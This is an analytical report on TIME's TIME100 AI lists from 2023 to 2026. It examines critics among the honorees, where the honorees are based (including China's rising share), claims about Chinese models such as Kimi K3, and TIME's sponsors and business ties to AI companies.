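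ITU's radio regulations bind governments, but its technical standards are generally voluntary. She can bring ministers and companies together and help poorer countries be heard, but she can't require an AI company to do anything. A good standard can still spread if companies need their products to work together.

Gill, whom TIME named in September 2024, had a similar role as the UN secretary-general's technology envoy. He was helping to prepare the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted later that month. It committed them to setting up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about how to govern it. This was a real diplomatic achievement, but it didn't require any company to change its models.

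### Why TIME chose Liz Shuler

Shuler leads the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions that represents nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). TIME's *Liz Shuler* (2026) describes her as the organizer of a plan to make AI a central issue in American elections.

According to TIME, the plan began in February 2026, when labor leaders warned Newsom that he could lose their support in a likely 2028 presidential run if he opposed AI regulation. Newsom had signed Wiener's second bill, but in October 2025 he had vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people.

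Less than four months after the warning, Newsom signed an executive order on job losses from AI. The order directs state agencies to develop policies, collect data and look for early signs of disruption. TIME concludes that the AFL-CIO's pressure "seems to be working." The timing is consistent with that, but Newsom was preparing to run for president and had other reasons to worry about voters' jobs. The order requires much less of employers than the bill he vetoed, so the unions don't yet have the protection they wanted.

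Shuler also hoped to make a candidate's response to AI job losses a test for union support. She wanted 16 million union members to vote in the November 2026 midterm elections, 2 million more than in 2022. The target is larger than the AFL-CIO's membership, so it must include people in unions outside the federation.

The federation's work on AI predates this campaign. In December 2023 it formed a partnership with Microsoft to teach union leaders about AI and give workers' views to the people developing it. The School Leader's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler Named to TIME’s Fourth Annual List* (2026), a repost of the federation's statement, says unions under Shuler have won contract protections on the use of AI at work and credits her with advancing bills in Congress and the states. The contracts are probably the more solid achievement, because employers have to follow them. National Press Club's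 *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* reports that Shuler complained in April that "no one has the will" on legislation.

At the same event she called unregulated AI the biggest threat to working people in her lifetime. She has also said repeatedly that unions don't oppose the technology itself. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that AI worries dominated much of the conversation at the federation's convention in June, but that unions also see work for their members in building data centers. The AI boom can help an electricians' union while threatening an office workers' union. Shuler has to represent both, which may be why she asks for regulation rather than a halt.

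### What earlier union leaders had already won

TIME named four union leaders in 2024, more than are known from the other three editions together. Pringle, the closest match to Shuler, was president of the National Education Association, the largest single union in the United States, with about 3 million members. Two months before the list came out, the union's delegates adopted its first policy on AI in education, which says that teachers must remain at the center of schooling. The policy could guide local unions in bargaining, but it didn't bind school districts.

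Stiehm was president of the Writers Guild of America West when screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it, and they must tell writers when material they give them comes from AI. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. But it put enforceable limits on AI across a whole industry, which is more than any legislator on the 2023 or 2024 list had achieved by then.

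The other two, Okinyi and Malgwi, spoke for people who do some of the worst-paid work in AI. Okinyi had worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor that OpenAI paid to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train ChatGPT to avoid them. Malgwi had moderated Facebook posts for Sama. In 2024 TIME listed Okinyi as chairperson of the Content Moderators Union and Malgwi as head of its Nigeria chapter.

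They followed Mathenge, whom Daily Tribune identifies as an organizer of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. He had also worked on the OpenAI project. TIME's reporting probably helped all three get onto the list. In January 2023 the magazine revealed that OpenAI's contractor paid some of these workers less than $2 an hour. In May it covered the meeting where more than 150 moderators voted to form a union.

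No one who speaks for data workers is among the known names for 2026, though some of the missing Shapers could be organizers. The only known honoree connected to this kind of work is Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models.

The harms that labor honorees talked about also changed. Mathenge, Okinyi and Malgwi described how making AI had harmed them. Pringle and Stiehm wanted a say in how their members' employers used it. Shuler worries that AI will replace workers across the economy, a concern that is harder to settle in a contract because it is partly a prediction.

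### Copyright: an artist, a lawyer and a newspaper

McKernan and Sulzberger are very different people with the same grievance. Kelly McKernan, a painter from Nashville, was one of three artists who sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney in January 2023, accusing them of training on artists' work without permission. Soon after TIME named McKernan as a Shaper, a judge threw out McKernan's own copyright claim because the paintings weren't registered with the US Copyright Office, but the case went on. By 2025, David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, was on the list as a Leader.

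TIME lists A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, as a Leader in 2026. His company sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to train AI models that it says now compete with the newspaper. OpenAI argues that this was fair use, which US law allows without permission. The Times spent $10.8 million on such litigation in 2024.

In a 2026 speech to publishers in Marseille, *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, Sulzberger said their profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about abuses by AI companies. He isn't against selling to those companies, though, and in 2025 the Times licensed its articles to Amazon for use in AI. The lawsuit is partly a way to set the price, because a company that might lose in court has more reason to pay.

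The State of AI noted that the suit was still going on when TIME published the list. If the Times wins, OpenAI may have to pay a great deal for past training, and other developers would probably buy more licenses. If the Times loses, publishers will have less bargaining power. Sulzberger can't control the ruling his influence depends on, but unlike Sanders, he doesn't need majority support.

News publishers had some representation on earlier lists. In 2024 TIME named Matt Topic, a lawyer who had sued OpenAI for smaller outlets such as The Intercept, in the Shapers category. In 2026 it named the head of the country's best-known newspaper in the Leaders category.

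Gordon-Levitt, an actor and filmmaker, made the 2026 list as a co-founder of the Creators Coalition on AI. According to The Express Tribune, he wants protections for creative workers and more say for artists and the public in how companies develop and use AI. Not all of the coalition's members oppose AI; one of them, Ben Affleck, sold an AI company to Netflix.

Gordon-Levitt's coalition is also not a union, so it has to rely on persuasion and its members' fame, while Stiehm's members could stop work until the studios agreed to terms. The coalition can speak for people in several professions at once, which no single guild can do. Its standards could end up in the guilds' contracts, but it can't enforce them on its own.

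### Campaigners, policy experts and a pope

Meredith Whittaker, a Shaper in 2023, runs Signal, a nonprofit messaging app that tens of millions of people use. She previously co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and worked at Google, where she helped lead a mass walkout. Kak, whom TIME named in 2024, is one of AI Now's two directors. Both women had also advised Khan at the Federal Trade Commission, and they lost some of their influence when she left.

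Signal gives Whittaker a platform but little direct power over AI. In 2023 she said Signal would leave Britain if the government forced it to weaken its encryption. She can't threaten OpenAI in a comparable way, because OpenAI doesn't need Signal.

Some campaigners with far smaller organizations had clearer results. Tania Rodríguez, a Shaper in 2024, belongs to Mosacat, a local group in Chile that fought a planned Google data center near Santiago over its water use. In February 2024 a court told Google to revise the plan, and soon after the list came out, Google said it would start again with a design that needed much less water.

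Pope Leo XIV leads an enormous institution but cannot regulate anyone outside Vatican City. Chow, who wrote his 2025 profile for TIME, puts the Catholic Church's membership at 1.4 billion. Leo had been pope for less than four months when the profile appeared. He said he chose his name partly because an earlier Leo had defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that AI raised new questions about labor and human dignity. He had given speeches before the list came out, but TIME chose him mostly for what it expected him to do next.

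### Are critics with institutions new?

The State of AI argues that the critics in 2026 "have institutions behind them, and that is new." It contrasts Sanders, Shuler and Sulzberger with the skeptics of 2023, whom it describes as researchers worrying in public.

As a claim about institutions, this is wrong. Murphy was a sitting senator when TIME named him in 2025, and *TIME100 AI 2025* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes an essay in which he accused the leading companies of perpetuating a "fraud" on Americans and racing to release AI that would destroy jobs. Pringle led a union of 3 million people in 2024. Khan is a stronger counterexample because her institution could take companies to court, and the pope leads an institution older and larger than any of the others.

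Whittaker is a weaker case. Signal is well known, but its size is little evidence of her power over AI, and her reputation as a critic came mostly from her earlier work. Her case does show that the description of 2023 is too narrow. That year's critics included four people who were not researchers in the field, namely Mathenge, McKernan, the European digital rights campaigner Sarah Chander and 18-year-old Sneha Revanur, who had founded a youth movement for AI regulation.

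The known names also don't show a rise in the number of such critics. Shuler is the only union leader known from 2026, and three of the 30 missing names would have to be union leaders just to match the 2024 number. There are probably fewer politicians too. Even with a full list, the politicians would have to be sorted by their views, because not all of them are critics. Al Olama promoted AI, and Sacks opposed much of the regulation that Murphy wanted.

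The best-known critics and their demands have changed. In 2023, the people on the list who wanted to halt the most advanced AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, ran small nonprofits, while in 2026 a senator is asking for a halt. Shuler's federation is several times larger than Pringle's union, and Sulzberger can pay for a lawsuit, whereas McKernan could join one only with lawyers working for a whole class of artists. The State of AI is right that these critics are more formidable than the skeptical researchers of 2023.

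But the critics on the 2026 list have less government power than those on the 2024 list. In 2024, Khan could demand documents and Stiehm had a contract. Now Sanders has a bill with poor prospects, Shuler has an executive order that is mostly about collecting information, and Sulzberger is waiting for a judge to rule. As of August 2026, none of them could order an AI company to do anything, though they have large followings, which can lead to new laws after an election.

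They also want different things, although The State of AI reports that Jacobs's letter with the list describes Sanders, Shuler and Gordon-Levitt as part of a growing coalition. In December 2025 Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers, but some of Shuler's members hope to build them. Gordon-Levitt wants creators to have a say in how companies use AI, and Sulzberger will license his articles to the right buyer. They could all support a law on transparency or consent, but a ban on superintelligence would do little for an artist whose work is already in a training set.

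The editors had a coalition in mind well before they published the list. In a February letter about opposition to AI, Jacobs (2026) wondered whether the United States was about to see a new political movement. He pointed to nearly 3,000 planned data centers and to local fears about them that had already affected elections in Georgia and Virginia. Six months later, TIME chose a senator and a union president who fit the idea of such a movement well. The movement may be real, but the list is weak evidence for it because the editors were already looking for one.

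## Which countries the honorees come from

About two thirds of the people TIME has named since 2023 work in the United States, including Sanders, Shuler and Sulzberger. The American share has changed little over that time. China's share has grown a lot, although a Chinese report on the 2026 list seems to show the opposite.

### Base country, nationality and ethnicity

An honoree's base country is where their organization has its headquarters, which often differs from where they were born or their family came from. Liang Mong Song is a Taiwanese engineer who worked at TSMC and Samsung before joining the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC in 2017. He counts toward China by base country and toward Taiwan by nationality. A count by ethnicity would group him with Fei-Fei Li, who was born in Beijing but has spent her career in the United States.

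Counting by birthplace instead of base country would change the totals for other countries too. India has two Leaders or Innovators in 2026 by base country, and counting by birthplace would add at least Arvind Krishna of IBM, Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech. Two 2025 honorees, Mike Krieger of Anthropic and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm, were Brazilians working for American companies.

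Base country is the most useful of the three for judging who controls AI, because a government can regulate, fund or block a company on its territory regardless of the chief executive's nationality. But it doesn't capture some of the variety among honorees. For example, Danielle Boyer, a 2026 Innovator who builds robots that teach Indigenous languages, is counted only as American.

The table covers everyone on the 2023 list, as named by Daily Tribune, and the 2024 list, as named by TIME. It also covers the Leaders and Innovators in all four editions, because those lists of names are complete. People without an organization count toward the place where they live and work. Anyone who fits two rows counts only toward the upper figure in each. Peter Steinberger, for example, created OpenClaw in Europe and later joined OpenAI.

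| Base country or region | 2023, whole list | 2024, whole list | 2023, Leaders and Innovators | 2024, Leaders and Innovators | 2025, Leaders and Innovators | 2026, Leaders and Innovators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65–69 | 62–64 | 32–35 | 25–27 | 32–33 | 32–33 |
| Canada | 4–5 | 3 | 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8–9 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Europe, including Britain | 13–16 | 13–14 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 1–3 | 4–5 |
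| India | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gulf states | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Latin America | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Others, including the UN | 1 | 5–6 | 1 | 1–2 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 48 | 40 | 48 | 51 |

Google DeepMind counts as European because its headquarters are in London, although an American company owns it. Counting it as American would move five people from the European total to the US total in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2026.

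### Did China's presence fall?

智东西 counted 11 honorees of Chinese descent in 2026, down from 13 in 2025. Its term, *huaren*, covers ethnic Chinese people anywhere in the world, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that fewer honorees came from China.

One of the 11 is Li, whose company World Labs is in California. The report also names Jensen Huang of Nvidia and C.C. Wei of TSMC among the previous year's honorees who are no longer on the list, so the figure of 13 almost certainly included an American company and a Taiwanese one.

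The 2026 count also looks incomplete by its own standard. It leaves out Mark Chen of OpenAI, though the same article describes his job; Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, who was born in Taiwan; and Hock Tan of Broadcom, who comes from an ethnic Chinese family in Malaysia. Adding them would bring the total to 14, which would turn the fall into a small rise unless the 2025 count had similar gaps.

Without Li, ten of the 11 names remain:

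- Liang Rubo of ByteDance
- Eddie Wu of Alibaba
- He Tingbo of Huawei
- Liang Mong Song of SMIC
- Stella Li of the carmaker BYD
- Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI
- Zhang Peng of Zhipu
- Deng Taihua of AgiBot
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Xiao Hong of Manus

Xiao, the Chinese founder of Manus, is the borderline case. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it at the end of that year for between $2 billion and $3 billion, according to 智东西. Meta still owned Manus when TIME published the list, but in July 2026 Tencent and other former investors were reportedly discussing buying it back at a similar price. Counting Xiao for China is defensible, but only as a judgment about where the company's people and technology came from.

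China therefore had nine honorees in 2026, or ten with Xiao, compared with three in 2023 and five in 2024.

The number for 2025 is less certain because the names of many Shapers and Thinkers are unknown. Four of that year's Leaders and Innovators were based in China: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Xingxing of Unitree and James Peng of the self-driving company Pony.ai. If 智东西's count of 13 was complete, at most ten people were in China after excluding Huang, Wei and Li. For 2025 to match the nine people in 2026, at least five Shapers or Thinkers would have had to be based in China, but those two categories had only one such person in 2023 and two in 2024. China's presence therefore almost certainly rose in 2026, and among Leaders and Innovators, where the count is certain, it at least doubled.

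Taiwan, by contrast, had Audrey Tang on the 2023 list and Wei on the 2024 and 2025 lists, but 智东西, which had the complete 2026 list, names nobody based there. TSMC still makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Wei's absence is almost as hard to explain by a lack of influence as Huang's.

### What the Chinese honorees represent

Yang and Zhang Peng run companies that mainly develop AI models. Zhang's company, Zhipu, went public in January 2026. According to 智东西, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model scored 88.2 in August on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. That was about three points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to the article, people generally consider the stronger model. The result shows that Zhipu can compete on a kind of work that customers pay for, though one benchmark can't settle which model is better overall.

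Wu and Liang Rubo run Alibaba and ByteDance, large internet companies that also build AI models. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Alibaba is a leading supplier of open models, which other developers can download and adapt, and Wu is now concentrating on making money from AI. Their influence comes as much from existing customers as from technology, because their models can reach hundreds of millions of people who already use their companies' products.

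He Tingbo and Liang Mong Song work on China's supply of chips, which American export controls have restricted. In May, Huawei presented an approach it calls the Tau Law, which aims to shorten the time signals take to travel through a chip, partly by folding its logic circuits. Chipmakers have traditionally improved processors by making transistors smaller, which is difficult without the most advanced foreign machines. Huawei forecasts that its approach will give its best chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, though the chips still have to be manufactured.

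Liang Mong Song works in chip manufacturing, and 智东西 credits him with narrowing the gap between SMIC and the world's leading chipmakers. The State of AI argues that his decisions limit what China can make. If so, he may matter more to Chinese AI than any of the model developers, who all need processors and can't count on buying American ones.

The other two executives' companies put AI into robots and cars. Deng's AgiBot sold 5,100 robots in 2025 and in April released a new model for controlling them. Stella Li's company, BYD, has trained its driver-assistance system on data from 3.15 million cars and processes data from more than 200 million kilometers of driving a day. Both fields were already on the list in 2025, when TIME named Wang for robots and Peng for self-driving cars.

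The mix of jobs among honorees based in China has narrowed. In 2023, TIME named Robin Li of Baidu, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the scientist Yi Zeng. In 2024, it named two company heads, the internet regulator Zhuang Rongwen, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the law professor Zhang Linghan. In 2026, all of them except Zhou are company executives. None of the known honorees based in China on any list is a campaigner, union leader or artist, though TIME has named such people in Kenya, Chile and India. China's political restrictions probably explain some of this, since independent organizing there is risky.

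None of the four Leaders and Innovators based in China in 2025 are on the 2026 list. Liang Wenfeng is the most surprising omission, because DeepSeek's R1 model had convinced many investors in January 2025 that China could build strong AI cheaply. But this looks like TIME's usual rotation, with Yang and Zhang Peng now representing China's independent model developers. Of the ten people in the recount, only Liang Rubo had been on an earlier list.

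### How good Moonshot's models are

TIME's main example of China catching up is Yang's company, Moonshot. The Express Tribune reports that Sam Jacobs cited Yang in his letter for models that occasionally outperform advanced American ones. TIME's *Yang Zhilin* (2026) is more cautious, attributing to Moonshot the claim that its newest model, Kimi K3, can rival the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on certain benchmarks.

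Outside evidence supports "occasionally". Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and that it consistently ranked among the top three models in the company's own tests. Arena, a company that ranks models largely by asking people to compare their answers, ranked it first. The Information specifies that K3 led an important coding leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Leading one leaderboard is an achievement, but people comparing answers may not notice which model would do better on a task that takes a day. OpenAI has released Astra since then.

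Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, went further, arguing that K3 was the first model to seriously challenge the idea that Chinese laboratories advance mainly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. K3's score is weak evidence for his claim. A distilled model should normally trail the one it learned from, so beating it suggests other skills, but a ranking can't show what data Moonshot used. A company could distill in some areas and do original work in others.

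K3 worried investors mostly because of its price. Moonshot promised performance close to Fable 5's at a fraction of the cost, and Asian markets fell. Such competition would make it harder for American companies to recover what they have spent on data centers. K3 is also open, so companies elsewhere can build on it without Moonshot's permission. TIME mentions rumors of a stock market listing that would value Moonshot at $50 billion, while Вильтовский gives its value as $30 billion.

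The State of AI concludes from the Chinese names and Jacobs's letter that "the frontier is no longer being described as American." This seems right about TIME's editors, who put Wu on the cover and, Вильтовский reports, consider the influence of Chinese developers impossible to ignore. As for whether the frontier has actually moved, the best evidence from the summer of 2026 is that Chinese models were close behind American ones overall and ahead on a few tests.

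### India, Africa and Latin America

Work on Indian languages has been the most consistent theme among TIME's Indian honorees. Vivek Raghavan's Sarvam AI builds models for these languages, which large American models have often handled worse than English. TIME had already named several people working on the same problem. In 2023 it chose Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India and Manu Chopra, whose company, Karya, pays rural Indians to produce language data. In 2025 it chose Mitesh Khapra of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whose group makes open datasets and tools.

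Saxena, also on the 2026 list, works on courts. That work resembles Nandan Nilekani's, who was listed as a Shaper in 2024. Nilekani helped create India's digital identity system and promotes using AI through public services. Sarvam needs to build a good model, whereas Saxena and Nilekani need judges or officials to adopt one, which may be harder.

African honorees have changed more. Four of the people on the 2023 list were based in Africa:

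- Pelonomi Moiloa, whose South African company works on African languages
- Kate Kallot, whose Kenyan company collects environmental data
- the Senegalese artist Linda Dounia Rebeiz
- the moderators' organizer Richard Mathenge

The only two honorees from Africa in 2024, Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi, both advocated for data workers. In 2025 TIME returned to business leaders, choosing Mfikeyi Makayi of KoBold Metals Africa, which uses AI to look for minerals, and Strive Masiyiwa of Cassava.

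Moustapha Cissé continues that shift. He previously led Google's AI laboratory in Ghana and now runs Kera Health Platforms, a health technology company in Senegal. TIME lists him as a Leader, alongside Altman and Musk. Among earlier Leaders, only Masiyiwa might count as based in Africa, and there is a strong case for calling his company, Cassava, British. Kera is tiny next to OpenAI, so TIME probably chose the category more for Cissé's standing in African AI than for his company's size. By building a company at home, he also offers a different model from the many African researchers who have left for Europe or America.

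None of the known 2026 honorees is from Latin America. The 2024 list included Tania Rodríguez, the Chilean campaigner. The 2025 Innovators included Alan Descoins, whose Uruguayan company, Tryolabs, builds AI systems for other businesses, and Ana Helena Ulbrich, whose Brazilian nonprofit, NoHarm, helps hospital pharmacists catch dangerous prescriptions. Thirty of the 2026 Shapers and Thinkers are still unknown, so the list may include someone from the region.

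### Europe, the Gulf and the Pacific

European honorees have mostly been British. Britain had at least 11 of Europe's 13 to 16 places in 2023 and nine of its 13 or 14 in 2024. Many of these British honorees worked at DeepMind or tested AI for the government.

The four clear European cases among the 2026 Leaders and Innovators are Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Josh Payne of London-based Nscale, Valerii Borovyk and Uljan Sharka.

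Borovyk's company, First Contact, makes drones for Ukraine's armed forces. The best-known people from military technology on earlier lists were Americans: Alex Karp of Palantir in 2023, Palmer Luckey of Anduril in 2024 and Brandon Tseng of Shield AI in 2025. Luckey and Tseng built large companies by promising what autonomous weapons could do. Borovyk's customers are fighting a war, so they find out within weeks whether a drone works, and other armies study what they learn. First Contact is much smaller than Anduril, but its wartime experience is a good reason to list him.

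Sharka runs Domyn, an Italian company that builds AI models for banks and other heavily regulated businesses. His closest predecessor is Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who was an Innovator in 2024. Both companies offer customers an alternative to American suppliers. Mistral is much better known, but Mensch is neither a Leader nor an Innovator in 2026, so TIME again seems to have chosen someone new from a familiar category. Yann LeCun counts as Europe's fifth known honoree because his new company is in Paris.

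The Gulf had three honorees in 2024: Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the head of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and two officials from the United Arab Emirates. Their countries had money and energy for data centers and wanted American chips. Tareq Amin of the Saudi company Humain made the list in 2025, but no honoree from the region is known for 2026. The Gulf's plans had not shrunk along with its number of honorees, so TIME may have found newer infrastructure stories in Oracle and Nscale.

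Hon Weng Chong of Australia's Cortical Labs has no close counterpart on the earlier lists. His company grows living human brain cells on chips and uses them to compute. Peter-Lucas Jones, a Shaper in 2024, also came from the Pacific, but his New Zealand organization, Te Hiku Media, builds speech technology for the Māori language. Jones has more in common with Boyer in the United States than with Chong.

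### Are there too many North Americans?

The list has also been criticized for including too many North Americans, who are a majority. The United States and Canada had 70 to 73 honorees in 2023 and 65 to 67 in 2024. In 2026 they have 33 or 34 of the 51 Leaders and Innovators, about two thirds, compared with roughly three quarters in 2023.

Including the known Shapers and Thinkers, 49 or 50 of the 70 names known for 2026 are North American. The final number of North Americans will probably be between 60 and 75, since about two thirds of the Shapers and Thinkers in 2023 and 2024 were North American. Nothing suggests that the 2026 list is unusually American compared with TIME's earlier lists.

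The location of the leading AI companies is one check on whether that is reasonable. TechNode (2026) reports that six of the ten companies on TIME's list of the most influential AI companies of 2026, published in April, are based in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face). Three are Chinese (ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu), and Mistral is French.

| | United States | China | Everywhere else |
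|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's ten most influential AI companies, 2026 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Leaders and Innovators, 2026 | 63–65% | 16–18% | 18–22% |

By this comparison, the American share of the people is about as expected, and China's is low. But the heads of all three Chinese companies are on the list of people, while Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Andy Jassy are not among the Leaders or Innovators. TIME seems to pick the top executive from a Chinese company and to be more willing to pick someone else from an American one.

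The comparison is weak evidence, because the same magazine made both lists. If its editors overrate American companies, they will probably overrate American people too, and the two shares will still match. With only ten companies, replacing one would also change a share by ten percentage points. The ten include no specialist chipmakers, not even Nvidia or TSMC, on which nearly all of them depend. An independent count of where the world's AI chips are installed would be a much better test of who has the computing power, though it wouldn't show who should represent artists or workers.

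The American majority comes mainly from people outside the companies that develop AI models. The 13 or 14 Leaders and Innovators of 2026 who come from model developers represent up to 11 companies. Three are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX), or four counting DeepMind, and four are Chinese. The others are Sarvam, Domyn and Canada's Cohere. Neither Sarvam nor Domyn competes with the strongest models, so TIME has spread these places more widely than a ranking by technical ability would. Of the other 37 Leaders and Innovators, 26 or 27 are based in the United States, including people who run American cloud providers, sell software to American lawyers or make films.

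The complaint is most convincing for jobs that exist everywhere, such as legislator. Every legislator known to be on the four lists is American: Anna Eshoo, Ted Lieu, Martin Heinrich, Scott Wiener, Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, which binds companies across the European Union, yet neither was on the 2023 or 2024 list. Neither Eshoo nor Lieu had passed a comparable law when TIME named them. That choice probably reflects an American magazine's familiarity with American politics, since the location of OpenAI's headquarters can't explain it.

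## TIME's sponsors, events and business ties to AI companies

TIME's familiarity with American politics is an innocent explanation for some of its choices. Money could also explain them, and would be a less innocent reason, since companies that use or sell AI sponsor TIME's events, advertise with it and license its articles. The State of AI raised the issue when the 2026 list came out. It objected that TIME has built a business on bringing the AI industry's leading people together and draws the guests from the list, but it found no sign that sponsors had influenced the names.

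### The 2026 dinner

According to The State of AI, Deloitte was the premier sponsor of the 2026 list, while Booking.com and the IT services company Cognizant were signature partners. TIME announced a dinner in San Francisco on September 14, where the chief executives of Deloitte Consulting, Booking Holdings and Cognizant were to speak. Honorees such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Doreen Bogdan-Martin were also to appear.

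TIME's own pages confirm much of this. TIME's *Events* page lists the dinner with the same date and city. *Panelists Discuss AI’s Potential Impacts, for Better or Worse, on the Economy* (Dodds, 2026) names Glenn Fogel of Booking and Ravi Kumar S of Cognizant as panelists alongside Bogdan-Martin, a 2026 honoree. Neither man is among the known honorees of that year. A sponsor can therefore get much of the list's prestige without being on it, so it has less reason to try to buy a place.

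TIME also holds events like this dinner for its lists on health, philanthropy and climate, and tells potential sponsors that more than 70% of attendees at its live events are influential leaders and business decision-makers. In September 2026 TIME (2026) published its first list of technology and data executives of the year, and held a dinner for them three weeks later. *TIME Accelerates Revenue Growth, Business Diversification and Global Expansion in 2026* (Sibley, 2026), a memo from TIME's chief executive, reports double-digit revenue growth and a record number of events.

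The State of AI also reports that TIME will launch an AI leadership forum in Washington in 2027 and is considering more abroad. The Washington forum would expand on the AI forum TIME held in New York in May 2026 and bring the sponsors closer to the officials who write AI rules.

### Sponsors of the earlier editions

Companies have paid for events around the list since it began. TIME (2023) announced Meta as the presenting partner of a dinner for women in AI and Intel as the presenter of a series of talks. TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that more than 60 guests came to the dinner, including a Meta vice president and honorees such as Fei-Fei Li and Sneha Revanur. The 2024 partners are listed in TIME (2024), and the 2025 partners in TIME's press release for that edition.

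| Edition | Event | Partners | Known honorees from those companies that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Women in AI dinner, October 12 | Meta | Yann LeCun |
| 2023 | Talks on accessible and responsible AI, planned for November | Intel | Sandra Rivera |
| 2024 | Dinner, September 16 | Cognizant (premier), Northern Data Group | None among the Leaders or Innovators |
| 2025 | Dinner, October 13 | PepsiCo (premier), Cognizant, General Catalyst, Qualcomm | Ravi Kumar S, Cristiano Amon |
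| 2026 | Dinner, September 14 | Deloitte (premier), Booking.com, Cognizant | None known |

The overlap is most striking in the 2025 edition, when the chief executives of two of the four partners were among the 24 Leaders. The choices of LeCun, Rivera and Amon are easy to justify without sponsorship, because LeCun was one of the most famous scientists in the field and Intel and Qualcomm are major chip companies.

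Kumar's place is harder to explain. Cognizant helps other businesses adopt technology, and two larger rivals, Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services, had no one among the 48 Leaders and Innovators of 2025. But the timing doesn't fit the idea that Cognizant simply bought his place. It was the premier partner in 2024, when Kumar wasn't on the list, and took a lesser role in 2025, when he was. In 2026 Cognizant sponsored the dinner again, and TIME gave a place to Nigel Vaz, who runs a competing consultancy, Publicis Sapient.

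Booking.com's ties to TIME also predate its role in the AI list. TIME (2024) named it premier partner of that year's general TIME100 Summit and Gala. It seems to want an association with TIME's events as a whole.

A less obvious overlap involves TIME's AI awards in Dubai. TIME (2024) announced that the partners for the February 2024 ceremony included Northern Data and AI71, a company set up by the Abu Dhabi research council that Faisal Al Bannai led. Seven months later, Al Bannai was one of only 15 Leaders on the 2024 list. He had a good claim to the place, since his council had released Falcon, one of the best-known open models of 2023, but readers of the list would have had no reason to suspect the connection.

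### Marc Benioff and Salesforce

Marc Benioff owns TIME and is chair and chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI software to businesses, according to his TIME author page, *Marc Benioff*. This is a bigger conflict of interest than any sponsorship. He and his wife, Lynne, bought the magazine in 2018 for $190 million. He has been its co-chair since that year, according to Masters of Scale's *Marc Benioff*.

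Salesforce had an executive on each of the first three lists, but no one from the company is among the known names for 2026. Its size and serious AI business could justify one place a year, though SAP, ServiceNow and Workday, which also sell AI software to businesses, had nobody among the Leaders or Innovators of 2025.

TIME disclosed its connection to Salesforce in at least one case. Its 2024 profile of Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, described the company's new benchmark for choosing language models and ended with a note that TIME's co-chair and owner runs Salesforce. Readers can consider that when judging the praise, but they can't tell from the note whether an equally good scientist at another company would have made the list.

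The list has also been useful to Salesforce's own business. TIME held talks at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, in 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 it also handed out a special print edition of the AI issue with insights from experts who were attending. In August 2025, TIME published an essay by Benioff, its owner and a Salesforce executive, on the same day as the third list, which included Salesforce's Adam Evans among its Leaders. *What the Agentic AI Era Means for Business* (Benioff, 2025) called AI agents, which Salesforce sells, the start of the biggest change to work in history. TIME labeled the essay as opinion.

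Salesforce's investments extend the conflict of interest to other companies. Its venture arm has invested in Anthropic, Cohere and Hugging Face, all of which have had people on the list. Anthropic would obviously be represented without that investment, but it is harder to be sure of this for smaller companies that Salesforce has invested in.

### Deals with AI companies

TIME also does business with some of the companies it covers. In June 2024 it signed a multi-year agreement that gives OpenAI access to TIME's articles and archive, with credit and links to TIME in ChatGPT's answers. The next month it joined a program in which the search company Perplexity shares advertising revenue with publishers. TIME has also worked with ElevenLabs on synthetic voices and with Scale AI on an AI feature for its 2024 Person of the Year.

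All four companies have had people on the list. Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity and Piotr Dabkowski of ElevenLabs appeared in September 2024, soon after their companies began working with TIME. In his letter that year, Sam Jacobs acknowledged that media companies "like TIME" were forming partnerships with leading AI companies, but he didn't name TIME's partners. He added that the results of such moves would probably determine who made the next list. He presumably meant their effect on the industry, but unfortunately his wording could also be read to mean that partnerships with TIME would influence its selections.

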